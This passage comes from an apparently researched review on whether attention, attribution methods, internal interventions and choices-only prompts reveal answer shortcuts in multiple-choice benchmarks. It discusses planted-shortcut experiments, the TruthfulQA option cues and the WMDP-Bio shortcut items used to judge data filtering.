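Attention weights are much easier to record than knockouts are to run, but in Laya they showed only roughly which parts of the prompt matter. Over 13 overlapping four-layer windows, the share of markers' attention that went to their own names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking that route. Over the 448 individual heads, the correlation between attention to names and the effect of disabling the head was 0.01.

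A head's attention to the option's own name can be a poor guide to its effect on the shortcut. One head in layer 16 gave the name 74.8% of its attention, more than any other head, but it wasn't among the 20 heads with the largest effects. Another, in layer 15, gave the name almost no attention, yet disabling it reduced the shortcut by 8.8 points, tied for the largest effect of any head. A head can contribute by preparing information that other heads use later, and that contribution doesn't show up in its own attention to the name.

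No small group of heads accounted for the shortcut either. Disabling the ten most important heads reduced it only from 75.0% to 66.9% on the two sets of options not used to choose them. Disabling the top 80 reduced it to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names also fell to 41.9%, so those heads are used for much more than reading names. A tester who disabled heads one at a time could easily conclude that the model had no shortcut.

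Probes have a related weakness, because the model may not use information at the layer where a probe can read it. In every version of Laya, a probe could identify an option's name from the marker's state in the first layer, long before the layers where blocking the names had much effect. This was true even of a version that the researchers had trained with changed and swapped names to stop it relying on them, which followed the name after a swap in only 10.9% of cases. The same caution applies to Wong and colleagues' early winner.

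It is also unclear whether such training removes a shortcut or only hides it. When Khan and colleagues blocked the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 of the specially trained version, the share of answers that followed the name rose from 11.2% to 55.9%. They infer that the model still processes the names but that the descriptions outweigh them. I think this result mostly shows what the model can do when little else is available, as a choices-only score does. Blocking the names lowered the share that followed the name from 11.2% to 4.7%, which is better evidence that the names still have some influence.

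### How far Laya's results extend

Laya is a small encoder whose attention runs in both directions. A text-generating model reads the prompt in order and has to produce a letter, so it may route the same information differently. One language model wrote all the questions, and there were only four sets of options. The inputs averaged about 100 tokens, much shorter than many medical or legal items. The test also set an option's name against its description, not the options against the question, so it doesn't measure how often language models rely on cues in the options of ARC or MMLU.

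## Does attribution catch shortcuts more reliably than behavioural tests?

A conflict test needs a tester who already suspects a particular cue. To test whether a model picks the option that stands out, for example, someone has to think of that possibility and write items in which that option is wrong. Attribution could in principle reveal cues that nobody has thought of, because it assigns credit for an answer to different parts of the prompt. Researchers have tested this advantage mostly on models that classify texts or images, not on multiple-choice items.

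### The best evidence for attribution

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied integrated gradients to three question-answering systems, each a small network that did a single task. One answered questions about images by choosing among 3,000 common answers, with 61.1% accuracy. The baseline was an empty question with the same image, so integrated gradients assigned all the credit to the question's words.

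In one example, the network correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were. But "symmetrical" got little credit, and the network gave the same answer when asked how spherical the bricks were and how fast the bricks were speaking. Across the dataset, most of the high-credit words were general ones like "what" and "how", while nouns often got very little credit.

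The researchers then kept only the words that most often received the highest credit. With "color" as the only word left, the network kept more than half of its original accuracy. With an empty question, it kept 44.3% of its original accuracy, so it still answered about 27% of the questions correctly (0.443 × 61.1).

They also used the high-credit words to write phrases that add nothing to a question, and put these in front of every question. The last three phrases in the table are controls, made from words with little credit:

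| Phrase before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |

If an answer counts only when the network gets it right with all three phrases in a set, accuracy is 19% for the high-credit phrases and 46.9% for the controls.

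A system that answered questions about tables was even easier to mislead. Four high-credit phrases, which the researchers tried both before and after the question, reduced its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Two control phrases reduced it only to 27.1%. The extra chances to fail with four phrases explain little of the difference, because just two of the high-credit phrases reduced accuracy to 5.6%.

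On the third system, a reading comprehension system, attribution helped predict which attacks would fail. Earlier researchers had tried to fool such systems by adding a misleading sentence to the passage. In 1,000 examples, these attacks failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a high-credit noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time otherwise.

Attribution helped Mudrakarta and colleagues find real weaknesses, but they didn't compare it with a behavioural search, such as trying hundreds of phrases and keeping the most harmful ones. They also needed a behavioural test to confirm the weaknesses, so they changed the questions and measured the effect on accuracy.

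### The items that attribution leaves out

In their analysis of image questions, Mudrakarta and colleagues left out every item for which the network's top answer stayed the same with an empty question. They explain that integrated gradients is not informative in these cases. By completeness, the credits add up to the change in the answer's probability between the empty question and the full one, so there may be little or nothing to divide among the words.

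The excluded items matter most here. The image has the same role as the options in a multiple-choice item, and a choices-only test detects answers that stay the same without the question. If the network also answered all of these questions correctly when it could read them, the exclusion removed 44% of its correct answers from the analysis. The researchers could identify these items only by running the network on empty questions.

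They didn't strictly have to exclude them all, because the probability of a top-ranked answer can still rise, which leaves some credit to divide. But when an answer is overdetermined, as in the finite-field item, we can't tell from the credits whether the model used the question.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

To measure how often attribution finds a shortcut, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. People can mark the words that ought to matter, but a model may use others. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend the planted shortcuts that Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used to test attribution on text classifiers. The procedure has five steps:

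1. Invent tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", that don't occur in the dataset.
2. Copy some of the examples, insert the tokens and change each label to match them. Add these copies to the dataset, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both models on new examples in which the tokens determine the label.
5. Rank the words in each example by their credit and check whether the planted tokens come first.

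The fourth step confirms that the model uses the shortcut. Models with the planted shortcut scored at least 99.7%, while the others scored 50%, which is chance.

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token indicated the label. In the second, a token indicated the label only if another token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. The table shows results for BERT on short film reviews. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting only the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others.

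| Attribution method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, overall size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, padding-token baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
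| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the prediction. The first two rows use the same gradient, a list of numbers for each token. Scoring tokens by the overall size of this list finds nearly every planted token, but averaging the numbers finds fewer than half because positive and negative values cancel out. For integrated gradients, changing only the baseline raises the precision for ordered pairs from 0.14 to 0.71.

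The best method for BERT did much worse on an LSTM, an older kind of network, where its precision was about 0.5 in six of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Gradient × input, which did badly on BERT, found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 for a token in context in long reviews. A method that works for one model or shortcut therefore may not work for another.

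### When the real cue also works

Planting a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, because the original cue may be enough. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues made the original cue useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every photograph with a positive label. The species then didn't predict the label, so only a model that used the artefact could be accurate.

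Researchers trained 100 image models with five kinds of artefact, and 70% of the models scored above 95%. In those high-scoring models, nearly all the credit should have gone to the area with the artefact, but none of the five attribution methods consistently assigned it there. The best method, SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, gave an average of 69% of the credit to an area that covered 40% of the image. The methods also tended to detect a watermark's presence better than its absence, though its absence is an equally good clue to the negative label.

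In a test on beer reviews, Zhou and colleagues again assigned the labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model scored over 97% but gave the articles only 8.6% of its attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words. Attention weights for individual heads in Laya were similarly uninformative. Models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words did much better. They nearly always selected the relevant articles, but sometimes included others unrelated to the label.

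The researchers also varied how useful the original image was. If each label stays correct with probability r, a model that ignores the artefact can score at most r. For a model that scores 100%, the artefact's Shapley value is

½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − accuracy without the artefact)].

Dividing this by the total gain over chance, 0.5, gives the artefact a share of at least 1.5 − r. With random labels (r = 0.5), its share must be 100%. With the original labels (r = 1), its share can be from 50% to 100%. It is exactly 50% if either the bird or the artefact alone is enough, and this equal split doesn't show which cue the model used. SHAP's credit for the watermark fell as r rose, as expected, but its credit for the other artefacts did not.

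### False alarms and unknown cues

It matters whether the original cue still works when researchers evaluate attribution. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a model on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs against bamboo. The model identified the correct class from the background alone 97% of the time, and the attribution methods highlighted the background in the original pictures. The researchers counted this highlighting as a success for the methods.

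Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was also accurate when shown only the animals. This undermines the assumption that the accuracy came entirely from the background. Like choices-only accuracy, accuracy on backgrounds alone doesn't establish that a model relies on that part of the input when it has the rest.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues later used a conflict test to identify models that relied on a planted cue, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added the cue to images the model had put in a different class and counted how often its answer changed to the cued class. They called a model a shortcut model if its answer changed more than 85% of the time, and normal if it changed less than 10% of the time for every cue.

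The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The table compares attribution maps for images with the tag to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the maps are identical.

| Method | Hand X-rays, shortcut model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dog breeds, shortcut model | Dog breeds, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
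| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The scores for the shortcut models are fairly high, so the methods highlight the tag. But they also highlight it in normal models that don't rely on it. On dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the normal model than for the shortcut model. These are similarity scores, not false-alarm rates, but someone looking at the maps could easily conclude that both models rely on the tag.

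The attribution methods did not reliably reveal the blur, even to someone who knew about it. This is worrying for multiple-choice tests, where the right options may differ from the distractors in general style. A difference in style is probably more like a blur than a tag, because it is spread over many words, none of which stands out.

People also struggled to use the attributions. In the 2020 study, 54 participants rated whether a company should sell a model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Across three attribution methods, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the background shortcut and 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model.

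In a later study of 200 participants, some knew about the possible cues in advance. With no explanation, the median rating for the shortcut model was 4. With SmoothGrad attributions it was 3, whether or not participants knew about the cues. Only the group that knew about the cues and used TCAV clearly rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a feature the user specifies, so someone has to suggest the cue first, as with a conflict test.

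### What attribution scores can't determine

Some of these failures have a mathematical explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of functions, one for each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function.

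The problem already appears with a single input. Suppose the input goes from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the real example, and the model's score rises from 0.60 to 0.90. Completeness then requires a credit of 0.30, but at least three kinds of model fit these numbers:

- The score rises steadily, so increasing the input slightly from 1 increases the score.
- The score reaches 0.90 halfway and stays there, so a small change around 1 has no effect.
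- The score reaches 0.98 halfway and then falls to 0.90, so increasing the input slightly from 1 reduces the score.

The credit of 0.30 can't tell us which of these models we have. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for anyone who uses only the credit to decide between two kinds of local behaviour:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the lowest probability of flagging a model that has the behaviour, and specificity is the lowest probability of clearing one that doesn't. If a rule has at least an 80% chance of flagging any model that depends on a feature, it also has about an 80% chance or more of flagging some models that don't. A tester could do as well by ignoring the attributions and flagging 80% of models at random.

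The theorem mainly assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range the tester cares about, and that the models are flexible enough to take many different shapes outside that range. Neural networks are generally flexible enough, but linear models aren't. The proof is for continuous inputs, but according to the paper, it extends to discrete inputs with enough possible values.

This is a worst-case result, so ordinary trained networks might still be easier to interpret. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could show which features a model was sensitive to and whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method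 did well on images.

None of this contradicts the near-perfect precision that Bastings and colleagues found for BERT. Their best method, which measures the size of the gradient, doesn't satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. They were also trying to find a planted word, not to predict the effect of a small change.

The theorem also doesn't affect some uses of complete methods. If the baseline is a different question with the same options, the total credit equals the measured effect of swapping the questions. A tester runs into problems when using one comparison to predict another, such as using credit relative to a blank question to predict how the model would respond to a slightly different question.

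*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which only one group of features is correlated. It also proves a positive result for methods that give credit to groups of features. The positive result supports treating related words as a unit, but it doesn't show which words in a question belong together.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the behaviour of interest and then running the model many times to look for it. If each random change has a probability s of revealing that the model depends on a feature, n changes reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The method never raises a false alarm for a model that doesn't respond to the feature at all. The number of runs needed rises quickly with the number of features. In their example with ten pixels, a 90% chance of detection takes about 20,000 runs. The method is a behavioural test, and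 like a conflict test it requires the tester to decide what to change.

### Recent evidence from language models

Most of these experiments used image models or older text classifiers. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attribution on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that the attribution method credited most, removed or replaced the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random selections of tokens. The win rate is the share of random selections that the attribution beats, so an uninformative method should score about 50%.

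The result depended heavily on what happened to the other tokens. For Llama 3.2 on an annotated version of SNLI, the tokens with the most attention had a win rate of 86.4% when the researchers deleted the rest, but 42.6% when they replaced the rest with tokens from other examples. In 5 of 28 combinations of model and task, switching between deletion and replacement moved attention's win rate across the researchers' 55% threshold for positive evidence. Testers face the same choice between blanking the question and replacing it with a random one.

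When Basu and Chakraborty deleted tokens instead of replacing them, attribution did worse than random selection in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. They planted no shortcuts, so we can't tell whether deletion or replacement gave more accurate results. But their random selections are a useful control, because removing most of a text usually changes the prediction whichever tokens remain. They also found no detectable relationship between win rates and how well the attributions matched the words people had marked as important.

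Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, make a comparison missing from the 2018 work. They changed texts in ways that should preserve the correct label and counted how often small classifiers changed their predictions. Explanation-guided testing found 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler methods, but much of the improvement came from also using a language model to rewrite the text.

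To isolate attribution, they used the same kind of rewriting and chose the target words either by attribution or at random:

| Kind of change | Words chosen by attribution | Words chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken or remove an important word | 4.63% | 3.91% |
| Insert a distracting word | 2.76% | 2.67% |

The figures are the share of altered texts that changed the prediction and passed automatic checks for meaning and fluency. Attribution improved the first result by about 18% in relative terms, which was statistically significant, but the difference for inserted words was not significant. The best-performing attribution method was occlusion, which is itself a series of small behavioural tests because it hides each word in turn and measures the change in the prediction.

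The checks also show that a raw count of changed predictions can be misleading. When Chen and Besenk deleted the word with the most credit from film reviews, one classifier changed its prediction 17.57% of the time. After they removed texts that failed the checks, the figure fell to 1.71%.

The most favourable recent result comes from *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), which divides credit between an image and a text, as we might between the options and the question. Planting a mark in the image raised the image's average share of the credit from 39.6% to 74.9%. The method flagged every case with an image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a text shortcut, with no false alarms. A different threshold raised detection of text shortcuts to 81.0%, but gave false-alarm rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on the two datasets.

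These are good results, but each group had only 10 or 15 inputs, and the researchers kept only shortcut cases where they had verified that the model followed the cue. They also looked for edits that changed the prediction, so the method combines attribution with behavioural testing.

Trusting an attribution when several methods agree on it isn't a safe alternative. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares methods that assign credit to features inside a language model. The methods' scores had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other but agreed poorly with the measured effects of changing the features. The methods were also much better at recovering sentiment that the researchers had added to a text (0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) than sentiment they had removed (0.520).

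### How the methods compare

On current evidence, attribution does not catch shortcuts more reliably than a well-designed conflict test. Studies with planted shortcuts can't show that it does, because they use behavioural tests to establish which models rely on the shortcut. Attribution is more useful for finding possible shortcuts that a tester can then check.

Interventions inside the model have had less testing of this kind. Besides the work on Laya, there is *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025), which identified neurons that inflated scores in models deliberately trained on benchmark data and used patching to suppress their effect. It covered only LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, and the relevant neurons differed greatly between architectures.

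In the table below, a false positive means wrongly concluding that a model given the full prompt relies on a shortcut, and a false negative means missing a shortcut it relies on.

| Method | Claim it tests | Causes of false positives | Causes of false negatives | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices-only prompt | The model can find the answer from the options | It uses the options only when the question is missing, or infers the question correctly | The cue needs both the question and the options, or the prompt discourages guessing | Answers only |
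| Conflict test | The answer follows the question or the cue when they disagree | The edited item is harder or ambiguous, and errors fall on the cued option by chance | The tester chose the wrong cue, or the model depends on the cue without following it | Answers only, but someone must write or find suitable items |
| Input attribution | Parts of the prompt contribute to the answer, relative to a baseline | Conspicuous text gets credit without affecting the answer, or an overdetermined answer leaves no credit for the question | The cue is spread over many words, or the method or baseline doesn't suit the model | Probabilities for methods that hide text, or gradients for the others |
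| Internal intervention | The answer depends on a particular state or connection | The intervention damages the model, or activates a route it doesn't normally need | Information takes another route, or the tester chose the wrong layers | Weights and internal states |

Choices-only prompts take little enough compute to run on every item. But the results vary between models, so Balepur and colleagues use a majority vote of three models in BenchMarker.

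### A direct comparison on multiple-choice items

No published study appears to have compared attribution with behavioural tests on multiple-choice items that contain a known shortcut. Researchers could do this by training copies of an open model on items with a planted cue, such as an unusual phrase in one option. Four kinds of model would cover the main ways in which the tests can go wrong:

| Model | What training teaches | Expected choices-only accuracy | Relies on a shortcut with the full prompt? |
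|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The question determines the answer, and the phrase appears in a random option | Near chance | No |
| Shortcut | The phrase marks the answer, and the question is irrelevant | High | Yes |
| Able but not reliant | The phrase marks the answer only when the question is missing | High | No |
| Combined cue | The answer is the option that repeats a word from the question | Near chance | Yes |

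A choices-only test should wrongly flag the third model and miss the fourth. The comparison would show whether attribution avoids these mistakes, and whether it avoids them more often than conflict tests do.

The researchers who train the models would use conflict items to confirm that each model learned what they intended. Separate teams would then examine the models without knowing the cue or seeing those items. If the teams could use the same items, the conflict test would automatically score best, because its results would already define the right answers. Each team should have the same number of model runs and report whether the model relies on a shortcut and, if so, which one.

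The tools for the attribution team already exist. *ABLE* (2026) calculates how much each word of a question contributes to the log-probability of each option, although its purpose is to compare models. By default it uses gradient × input, a method that did badly on BERT, so the team should try several methods and practise first on models with other planted cues.

The experiment would need many models, because even if a method caught 18 of 20 shortcut models, its true detection rate could be from about 70% to 97%. Researchers would also need to vary the cue, since a method that finds an unusual phrase may miss a difference in style.

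A fifth kind of model would be trained only on items where the question and the cue point to the same option. It would be the most realistic kind, because the two usually agree in ordinary benchmarks. The design wouldn't determine which one the model learns to use, so the researchers would have to find out with their secret conflict items. The model might use the question on some items and the cue on others.

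## What did removing the question show about TruthfulQA and WMDP?

TruthfulQA and WMDP are multiple-choice benchmarks that AI developers use as evidence about safety. TruthfulQA is meant to test whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, so a high score is reassuring. A high score on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is worrying because the benchmark is meant to measure how much a model knows about subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Researchers could still find many of the right answers in both benchmarks after hiding the questions.

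### A decision tree that never sees the question

TruthfulQA, released in 2021, has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a false belief. Each question comes with several true and false reference answers, written mainly to help judge answers that models write in their own words. Many of these reference answers paraphrase one another to cover different wordings. TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, MC1, with one right option and several wrong ones per question.

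Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed with Mark Kurzeja that the overlap between options gives away many of the answers. Their decision tree has three steps:

1. Cross out every option that implies another option. Only one option is right, so an option can't be right if its truth would make another one true as well.
2. Go back to the full list and look for the odd one out.
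3. Keep the result of whichever step left fewer options, and pick one of those at random.

One item asks whether water can be turned into wine. The options are that it can't, that miracles allow it, that Jesus did it, and simply that it can. The second and third options each imply the last, so the first step eliminates them. Guessing between the remaining two would be right half the time. Looking for the odd one out is easier here because only one option is negative, and the tree correctly picks it.

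Turner worked through 256 of the questions by hand to estimate how well the rules would do:

| Method | Sees the question? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 22.4% |
| Crossing out options that imply others, then guessing | No | 57.1% |
| Picking the odd one out | No | 73% |
| Decision tree, applied by hand | No | 79.6% |
| Decision tree, applied by Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 66.6% |
| GPT-4 at its release | Yes | 60% |
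| Best result as of November 2024 | Yes | 80.8% |

Both rules failed on only 37 of the 256 questions. The 79.6% may be slightly too high, because Turner later learned of a logical error in how he had applied the first rule. It also depends on one person's judgement of which option is the odd one out, and the right answer may stand out more to someone who already knows it. The 66.6% is more reliable, since Gemini received only the options and had to apply the rules itself.

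Turner told Gemini what to look for, though. The experiment shows that the options carry a lot of information and that a model can use it when given the method. It doesn't show that GPT-4 or any other model got its published score this way.

### The reply and the two-option version

The benchmark's makers agreed that there was a problem but doubted it had affected past results much. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explained that the original method scored each option separately, so a model couldn't compare them. Other testers later started putting all the options into one prompt, which lets a model use both rules. Some papers still use the original method, such as *No One Size Fits All* (2026), so the decision tree isn't a reason to dismiss every MC1 score.

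Evans and colleagues also released a new version with only two options per question. They chose each wrong option by hand to express the misconception the question is about, and kept it similar to the right one in format and length where they could. With two options, a model can't find the answer by eliminating paraphrases or picking the odd one out.

They then ran the same models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, on both versions. They report a very high correlation between the scores but give no coefficient. Nearly all the models did better on the new version. They argue that capable models should have done better on the old version if the extra options had helped them find the answer. They conclude that models weren't significantly exploiting the problem and that past results are probably valid.

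I don't think the higher scores on the new version show quite that much, because guessing is also easier with two options. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest. It scores 80% on the two-option version and about 69% on MC1. Then suppose comparing the options gives it the answer to a quarter of the MC1 questions it doesn't know. This inflates its MC1 score by almost eight points, to about 77%, which is still lower than its score on the two-option version.

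But if the same model had applied the decision tree to every question it didn't know, it would have scored about 92% on MC1, well above its 80% on the new version. Given the comparison, the models that Evans and colleagues tested probably weren't using the rules consistently, though they may have used them some of the time.

The correlation mainly supports the rankings. If one of these models beat another on MC1, it probably beats it on the two-option version too, so the paraphrases can't have determined many of those comparisons. But the correlation can't show that the scores were right, because it would be just as high if the shortcut had added five points to every model's score. It is also weak evidence about later models, which may be better at comparing options. Evans and colleagues recommend the two-option version for that reason.

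General capability could also explain the correlation between the two versions. Turner cites a correlation of 0.81 between MC1 accuracy and a measure of general capability, and Evans and colleagues note that the most capable models now often get the highest scores. If capability raises scores on both versions, the scores will correlate strongly even if one version partly measures skill at taking tests.

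The two versions also share their questions and many of their answers. If true answers tend to have a certain style, that cue would raise scores on both versions.

### Six features of the wording

True answers in TruthfulQA do have a recognisable style. Namjoo and colleagues took the 790 pairs in the two-option version and split them into 1,580 separate answers, half true and half false. They described each answer by six features that anyone could count without understanding it:

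- whether it opens with a negation such as "no"
- how many negations it contains
- how much hedging it contains
- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- how much it repeats words

They then trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability that the answer is true. They gave it no questions and tested it only on pairs held out from its training data. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

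Most of this comes from negation. About 25% of the true answers start with a negation, compared with 6% of the false answers. Removing the count of negations lowered accuracy to 62.5%, while removing any other single feature lowered it by less than a percentage point.

The six features give clearer evidence of a shortcut than a language model's choices-only score does, because a feature such as the number of negations contains no knowledge of the facts. TruthfulQA's options are often complete statements, so a model that knows the facts can tell that water doesn't turn into wine without seeing the question. When Chandak and colleagues got 83% on this version by training a model on the options alone, some of that score may have come from knowledge.

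However, the people who wrote the answers had some reason to use negation, because a question about a misconception often invites a false yes, and the truthful reply is then no. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that wording in a general test of truthfulness shouldn't reveal so much about which answer is correct. I agree, because a model that denied everything would look more truthful than it is.

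To see whether the cues affect comparisons between models, the same researchers removed pairs until the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%, which left 476 pairs. They ranked 14 open models on these pairs and on the full set, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.915. Random sets of 476 pairs gave an average correlation of 0.961, and 8% gave less than 0.915. The change in ranking is therefore within the range expected from deleting pairs at random. Most of the 14 models were small, so larger ones might behave differently.

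A model can also make little use of a very strong cue. HaluEval QA tests whether models can recognise hallucinated answers. In Namjoo and colleagues' audit, the hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Turner and Kurzeja found that calling every answer of more than 27 characters a hallucination gives 93.3% accuracy. GPT-3.5 scored only 62.6%, far less than it would have scored by relying on length.

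### Sorting WMDP-Bio with choices-only prompts

The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions with four options each. They cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but that the benchmark's makers considered safe to publish. A high score doesn't mean a model can help someone build a weapon, because that would also take practical skills the test doesn't cover.

Developers still cite WMDP when they release models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 91% on the biology questions, against a human baseline of 61%, along with results on harder tests of laboratory troubleshooting. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta compared its model with three existing open models on many tests, including WMDP. Meta's model did about as well as the others or worse, and Meta used this as part of its case for releasing the weights.

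In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether a model stays ignorant of dangerous biology if its developers remove the relevant texts before training. They needed a cleaner measure than WMDP-Bio because they found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on it, so a model could do fairly well while knowing almost nothing about the subject.

Suppose, for example, that an item asks why leaves look green. The right option explains that chlorophyll absorbs red and blue light and reflects more of the green, while the other options are "cold soil", "strong wind" and "too much water". Someone who knows no botany can pick the right option by choosing the longest one.

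O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer options from WMDP-Bio without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three models answered the same 405 items correctly, about 32% of the benchmark, and the researchers classified these as shortcut items. They called the remaining 868 items WMDP-Bio Robust.

If the three models had succeeded independently of each other, all three would have correctly answered about 179 of the same items (0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 × 1,273). The actual overlap is more than twice that, so something about these items makes them easy to answer without the question.

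One possible reason was that the models remembered the benchmark's answers from training. WMDP came out in March 2024, and the researchers included Llama 3.3 because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023. An item counted as a shortcut only if all three models, including Llama 3.3, got it right. If that date is correct, memory of the published benchmark can't explain any of the 405 shortcuts.

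The name "Robust" is a little too strong, though, because an item stays in that set even if two of the three models solved it without the question. The published figures imply that Llama 3.3 answered about 291 of the 868 items (33.5%) correctly from the options alone. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing, even though the selection had already removed many of its correct answers, so some cues remain.

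The 405 items also involve biology. In the example about leaves, a botanist could pick the right option because it is the only one that states a fact about leaves. The sorting procedure doesn't distinguish that botanist from someone who picked the longest option.

### What remained after filtering

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from unfiltered text. For the "strong filter", the researchers removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words, which was 8 to 9% of the documents. The "weak filter" was the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and allowed some of them back in. These are the models' scores with the full prompt:

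| Training data | All 1,273 items | 405 shortcut items | 868 robust items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

(For the strong filter, the scores on the two subsets imply about 39.3% overall, so one of the three figures is slightly off.)

The filtered models score 15 or 16 points above chance on the whole benchmark, which could suggest that they still know a fair amount, but only 9 or 10 points above chance on the robust items. The strong filter looks better on the whole benchmark because it gives the lower score, while the weak filter looks better on the robust items. However, a gap of less than a point on 868 items could easily be luck.

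The result looks different when measured as the share of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing that each filter removed. The weak filter removed 42% of that advantage on the whole benchmark and 51% on the robust items, so including the shortcut items understates its effect. The strong filter removed practically the same share on both, 46% and 47%.

The middle column of this table surprised me most. Removing biology texts from the training data with the strong filter lowered the score on the shortcut items by 24 points, compared with less than nine on the robust items. The filter shouldn't have mattered much if models answered the shortcut items purely from their form, so the unfiltered model was evidently using a good deal of biology even on the shortcut items. The filtered models also scored below the 46% that comes from always picking the longest option, so they can't have followed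 that rule consistently.

The filtered models could also have scored lower because the filter removed exam-style texts, leaving them with less practice at multiple-choice tests. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples from other subjects. Both gained about two points on the robust items, so the gap between them stayed nearly the same.

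O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models by scoring each option separately instead of showing the options together, using 1,076 items that make sense in that format. The unfiltered model got 36.34%, while the filtered models fell to about chance. Some of the filtered models' above-chance performance on the robust items may therefore come from comparing options. But separate scoring is also harder and could miss weak knowledge that a list of options helps a model use.

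### How the errors affect judgements about safety

On a test of dangerous knowledge, any points a model gains from cues make the safeguard look less effective. If a filter removed all the relevant knowledge, but the model still got the 405 shortcut items right through their wording and guessed on the rest, the model would score about 49% on WMDP-Bio. Someone who expected 25% from a model without that knowledge would conclude that the filter had largely failed.

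The same problem affects unlearning, where researchers try to remove knowledge from a model after training. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, wanted to start from items whose answers their model had learned. They kept the 172 WMDP-Bio items that the small model gemma-2b-it got right in all 24 possible orders of the options. This requirement filters out lucky guesses and preferences for a letter, but a model can still pass an item by choosing the longest option if that option is correct.

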